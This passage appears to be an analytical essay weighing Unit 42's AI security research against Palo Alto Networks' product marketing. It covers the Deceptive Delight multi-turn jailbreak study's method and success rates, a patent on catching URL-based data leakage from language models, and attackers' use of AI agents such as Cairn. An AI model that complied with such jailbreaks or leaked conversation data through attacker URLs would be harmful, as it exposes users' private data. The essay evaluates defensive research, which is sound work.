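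Promotion sometimes comes before the research. Several *Threat Frontier* authors also wrote for a six-part technical series on generative AI. The fifth part, *GenAI Security Technical Blog Series 5/6* by Kutt, An and colleagues, discussed how to make AI trustworthy, but readers first saw a notice about the company's new AI products.

The company has also used research on one problem to promote a product that doesn't address it. On 12 May 2023, Palo Alto Networks (2023) quoted the scam study's two large percentages in a post about the new firewall labels for OpenAI. The figures made ChatGPT seem dangerous, but the study was about fake versions of it, and the labels control employees' use of the real one. The company said in the same post that other subscriptions had already dealt with the scams.

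### Whether the research or the products came first

If the research drives the products, it should generally come first. The scam study is only weak evidence of this. It appeared just over a year before the company announced its three AI products, but it covered familiar fraud that the company's older products were built to catch, not prompt injection or weaknesses in a company's own AI applications. The first ChatGPT controls came out in the same month as the study, which left little time for one to lead to the other.

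For model safeguards, by contrast, the product came first. The company announced AI Runtime Security in May 2024, five months before Unit 42 published Deceptive Delight, its first jailbreak test with measured results. That article can't have prompted the product, although earlier unpublished tests might have.

The JavaScript work shows how misleading publication dates can be. Unit 42 published the full study in December 2024, but it had already said in October that the detector was protecting customers. Going by those dates, the product came first, even though it clearly came out of the research. A security company has a good reason to delay publication, since describing an attack before the defence is ready could help criminals. The delay also lets the marketing department announce a threat and a solution together.

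Patent records show some of the earlier work. On 24 June 2024, Palo Alto Networks applied for a patent on a way to stop AI applications from leaking data, according to IP Author's *Inline Detection of Prompt Induced Generative AI Application Data Leakage*. The proposed system checks a language model's answers for web addresses that point to suspicious servers, which an attacker could use to carry private data out of a conversation. It then acts on what it finds, for example by adding the server to a block list. The patent examiner rejected the application twice, largely because an earlier patent covered similar ideas, before allowing it in April 2026.

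The filing shows that someone at the company was working on attacks through prompts at least four months before the published jailbreak test. It doesn't show when the work began or whether Unit 42 was involved. The June filing also came after the company announced AI Runtime Security.

Internal records could settle whether the research or the products came first. The most useful would be the first planning documents for AI Runtime Security, the dates of the earliest jailbreak experiments, and any messages in which product staff used the results. The company's account would be much stronger if the plans cited those experiments, but evidence that marketing staff chose the research topics to fit a launch would support the sceptics. It would also help to know which studies the company decided not to publish, especially any that found little danger or showed its own products failing.

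## Whether the findings can be relied on

Of Unit 42's AI research, the jailbreak tests are the easiest to check, because the unit described its method in detail.

### How far outsiders can check the jailbreak tests

Deceptive Delight, from October 2024, is a jailbreak spread over several messages. Newer models have long since replaced the eight that Unit 42 tested, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. They are still a good example of how the unit measures a jailbreak.

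Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics in six categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm. For each topic, the researchers prepared five test cases and ran each one five times on each of the eight models, for a total of 8,000 runs (40 × 5 × 5 × 8). Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5, once for harm and once for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was. A run counted as a success only if it scored at least 3 on both. Without the quality score, a vague answer that only mentioned a weapon might have counted.

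When the researchers asked for the unsafe material directly, they got it 5.8% of the time on average. With the jailbreak, the attack success rate was 64.6%. It ranged from 48% for the most resistant model to 80.6% for the least, according to SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers*. The comparison with direct requests is important because a high jailbreak success rate alone could have meant only that the models had weak guardrails.

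The 8,000 runs covered only 40 topics, and each model faced the same topic 25 times. This repetition makes them weaker evidence than 8,000 runs on different topics would be, and the result depends heavily on which topics the researchers chose. Success rates varied between categories, but Unit 42 acknowledged that its choice of topics may have biased those differences.

The researchers switched off the content filters to test the guardrails inside the models. This was reasonable, since a good filter could have hidden a weak model, but it means the 64.6% success rate doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a finished product with its filters on. Unit 42 expected the jailbreak to mislead filters too, because filters are simpler than the models they protect. It didn't test this, and it still recommended filters as a "robust secondary layer of defense". SC Media compared the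 result with a Pillar Security report that found about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeeded. Those attempts used many techniques, so filters may explain only part of the gap.

Unit 42 used a model as the judge because there were too many answers for people to score. It published the scoring instructions and cited earlier research in which a model judge had matched the correct verdict 90.7% of the time. But that figure came from a different test, and Unit 42 did not report comparing its own judge's scores with human ones. An error rate of about one in ten couldn't explain the difference between 5.8% and 64.6%, but it could easily distort the 5.8%, which is smaller than the error rate.

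The missing model names are a more serious problem. Unit 42 said it couldn't test every model and didn't want to create a false impression of any provider. This has some merit, because naming eight models could have made untested ones look safer. But customers couldn't tell whether they were using the model at 48% or the one at 80.6%, and nobody could check later whether a provider had fixed the weakness. Other researchers could try the jailbreak on models of their choice, but they couldn't reproduce Unit 42's numbers.

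Unit 42 disclosed slightly more in its 2025 study of 17 chatbot products, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. It withheld the products' names for the same reason, but said it had chosen them from a top 50 list published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also dated the findings to 10 November 2024. Readers could therefore narrow down the candidates but not match a product to its result. Anonymity was arguably more harmful here because the public was using these products. Users of one, labelled "App14", had no way to know that it could still leak text from its training data.

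### The unit's changing view of attackers' AI use

The starting point was the "evolutionary, not revolutionary" verdict in *Threat Frontier*. Unit 42 then had evidence of one group using AI tools and had seen attacks on a scale that suggested AI use, but it pointed out that attacks don't come with a "Powered by AI" label.

In March 2026 the unit was still unimpressed by malware that used AI. It examined two programs that used language models while running, according to SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026). One stole information and contacted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model. According to daily.dev's summary of the research, this program logged the names of techniques for avoiding detection but never carried them out. The unit called this "AI theater". The other program did use a model to judge whether a computer was safe to infect. Two samples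 can't show what attackers in general were doing, but a company trying to frighten customers would probably not have dismissed one of them as theater.

Andy Piazza took a similar view in an interview for Unit 42 later that year. He said AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences, and the article mentioned a "hype cycle" driven by market demand.

The unit then gave two very different assessments in the same week of August. On the 25th, McBroom (2026) reported in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* on 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers protected by Cortex XDR, and the company's products had detected all of them with the methods they use for other malware. The other samples were mostly researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware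 with an AI brand name. McBroom concluded that AI had changed how people wrote malware but not how it ran.

This is reassuring about the 405 samples, but less so about AI-written malware in general. Unit 42 took the samples from WildFire, VirusTotal and published research, so they couldn't include malware that nobody had noticed. It then searched customers' data for those exact files, which would miss any version an attacker had changed. Seven of the 12 were versions of the FunkSec ransomware that its makers had built within six days. Others had only a loose connection to AI, including one that the unit counted because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed bait.

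AI's role can also be invisible in the finished program. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from a rival company, discusses VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework that one developer built with a commercial AI tool. Analysts first thought it was the work of a coordinated team, and they learned how it was made from the developer's poor security, not from the code.

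Another competitor, Arctic Wolf, was less reassuring about existing defences. In research on AI and malware, it found that signature-based antivirus, which looks for known patterns, had missed 39% of 22,331 files at the time Arctic Wolf collected them. This is consistent with McBroom's view, since he also credited tools that watch what a program does, but it means that a customer's safety depends on which existing defences it has.

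The bigger weakness of the August report is the age of its data. Despite the title, the customers' data ended in June 2025, 14 months before publication, and AI models improved a great deal in that time.

On 26 August, the day after McBroom's report, Sam Rubin told journalists that AI had brought "a generational shift in cybersecurity". Kapko (2026) reports in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* that the unit warned that attackers now had the advantage over defenders. Rubin said organisations were "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly" to attacks at machine speed. He relied on the company's own tests of advanced models and on a live investigation in which an attacker's agents took under ten hours to do work that he estimated would once have taken at least ten days.

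The two assessments can both be true, because McBroom counted malicious files, while Rubin was talking about agents that carry out an intrusion. An agent can log in with a stolen password and use the victim's own software, which leaves little for a malware scanner to find. Even if a security product raises an alert, the attacker may have finished before anyone reads it.

The broader conclusions are harder to reconcile. McBroom wrote that organisations with strong, layered defences were "well positioned to detect these threats as they evolve". Both conclusions suited the company, since one implied that its products worked and the other gave customers a reason to buy more.

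Rubin's warning also went further than his public evidence, since one fast intrusion shows that such attacks are possible but not that attackers are winning more often. Sherrod DeGrippo, the unit's vice president of threat intelligence, was more measured at the same briefing. She said attackers were using AI at every stage but still "piece by piece", not yet in fully automated attacks.

### Evidence from the autumn intrusions

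The unit published several more cases between September and November. How sure it could be that attackers had used AI varied a lot.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 September, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the intrusion Rubin had mentioned. During ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that AI agents had done the work. An extortionist has good reason to boast, but the investigators also saw requests going to several models in parallel, structured notes used to pass information between agents, and scripts that they were highly confident AI had written. An agent had also followed the attacker's instruction to leave an 80-page report on the victim's security weaknesses.

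Together, these points make the use of AI very likely. The other details are harder to check because Unit 42 didn't name the victim. Kapko reported that the attacker had exploited 50 applications, but Cruz and colleagues counted more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, so one account may be a garbled version of the other. The time saved is also only an estimate. Cruz and colleagues estimated that people would need about two weeks for the same work, a little more than Rubin's minimum of ten days.

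The evidence in another September report was much weaker. Unit 42 saw an attacker repeatedly correct faulty scripts and called this trial and error "consistent with LLM usage", but people without AI also fix scripts this way.

Porat and Fakterman's *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (15 October 2026) describes spying that Unit 42 observed from October 2025 to April 2026. Several of the attackers' scripts contained chatty, step-by-step notes explaining the code to the person who had asked for it, according to The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026). This is good evidence that a model wrote the scripts. Unit 42 couldn't tell whether someone had copied them from a chatbot or an AI agent had deployed them itself. If someone copied them, AI helped with the programming but didn't run the attack,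 and "AI-powered" would overstate its role.

The best evidence came from attackers' own records. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, describes attackers who used Cairn, a free tool that lets language models test a network's security by attacking it. Zorz explains in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) that the model reviews the information it has, chooses an action and carries it out. Cairn records the result, and the cycle repeats. These records let the unit identify the models without guessing from the style of a script. Of the 25 operations, 13 used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu and 12 used models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

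The attackers targeted at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at ten. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million members' records. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that this doesn't prove the attackers copied them all. Unit 42 couldn't match each of the 25 operations to a target, so it's also unclear how many succeeded.

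People still chose the targets and goals, and for one company they supplied network addresses and shared passwords gathered beforehand. Unit 42 judged that AI had let the attackers try more targets but had not made the attacks more complex. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and old software flaws, so patching and better control of accounts would still help. Piazza told Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, that automation let attackers "hit more targets faster". This assessment is closer to the unit's position in 2024 than to Rubin's warning in August.

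Outsiders have confirmed the general pattern, though not the details of the unit's cases. On 20 October, more than three weeks before the unit's report, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups were misusing Cairn. Greig (2026) reported in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that Amazon had found an exposed Cairn server in September and could read the operator's instructions and the history of attacks on universities in East Asia. Google saw Cairn used against American aerospace companies, and the FBI warned about Artex, a similar tool.

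Amazon and Google also sell security services, so they share some of Palo Alto Networks' incentives, but the FBI doesn't. Amazon also reported failures, including an operation that failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In the one successful line of attack, the agents appeared to have found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software. Unit 42 claimed less than that for the attackers in its own Cairn case, so its November judgement doesn't look exaggerated.

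### Commercial pressure on what the unit publishes

The most direct allegation of commercial interference concerns a report on espionage rather than AI. On 5 February 2026, Unit 42 described a group that had broken into organisations in 37 countries. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) noted that the company blamed only a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia", although some of the targets resembled those of past Chinese attacks.

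The following week, Reuters reported that the company had deliberately left China out. According to the Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that a draft had connected the hackers to Beijing and that executives had ordered the change. The executives reportedly feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. In January, Reuters had reported that China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto Networks.

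The company first replied that "attribution is irrelevant". Its communications chief, Nicole Hockin, then said the wording had nothing to do with China's procurement rules and that any suggestion otherwise was "speculative and false". She said the wording reflected how best to inform and protect governments. In the replies that Reuters quoted, Hockin disputed the motive but didn't say whether an earlier draft had named China.

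The sources were anonymous, and they didn't identify the executives or give the draft's exact words. But other evidence makes their account plausible. Palo Alto Networks had blamed China for hacking as recently as the previous September. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the rival company SentinelOne, linked the campaign to China. There were also strong hints pointing to China in the published report, such as working hours that fitted China's time zone and attacks on Czech government systems after the country's president met the Dalai Lama.

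A company can have good reasons to leave a government's name out. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that companies with local staff have to consider whether naming a government puts them at risk. Readers would still want to know whether a conclusion had changed for that reason.

Executives reportedly chose to say less about Chinese spies, even though exposing them would probably have brought the company good publicity. Sceptics usually worry about the opposite, that a company will overstate a threat to get publicity. If executives could soften this report, they could presumably soften one about AI too.

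There is no comparable allegation about the AI research. One possible conflict is that Palo Alto Networks works with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models its researchers may need to criticise. Unit 42 did name both companies' coding tools in its July 2026 report on an autonomous hacking campaign, but the findings were hardly damaging to either company. The attacker had mainly used DeepSeek, and Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* counts only ten interactions with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly to check connections. Unit 42 couldn't confirm that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex, because conversation logging was off.

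The company also continued to name China. In the November report on Cairn, Unit 42 said with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were gathering intelligence linked to China, though it had not confirmed that the Chinese government was involved. By then Reuters had embarrassed the company over its silence in February, so the report doesn't show how freely the researchers could write before that.
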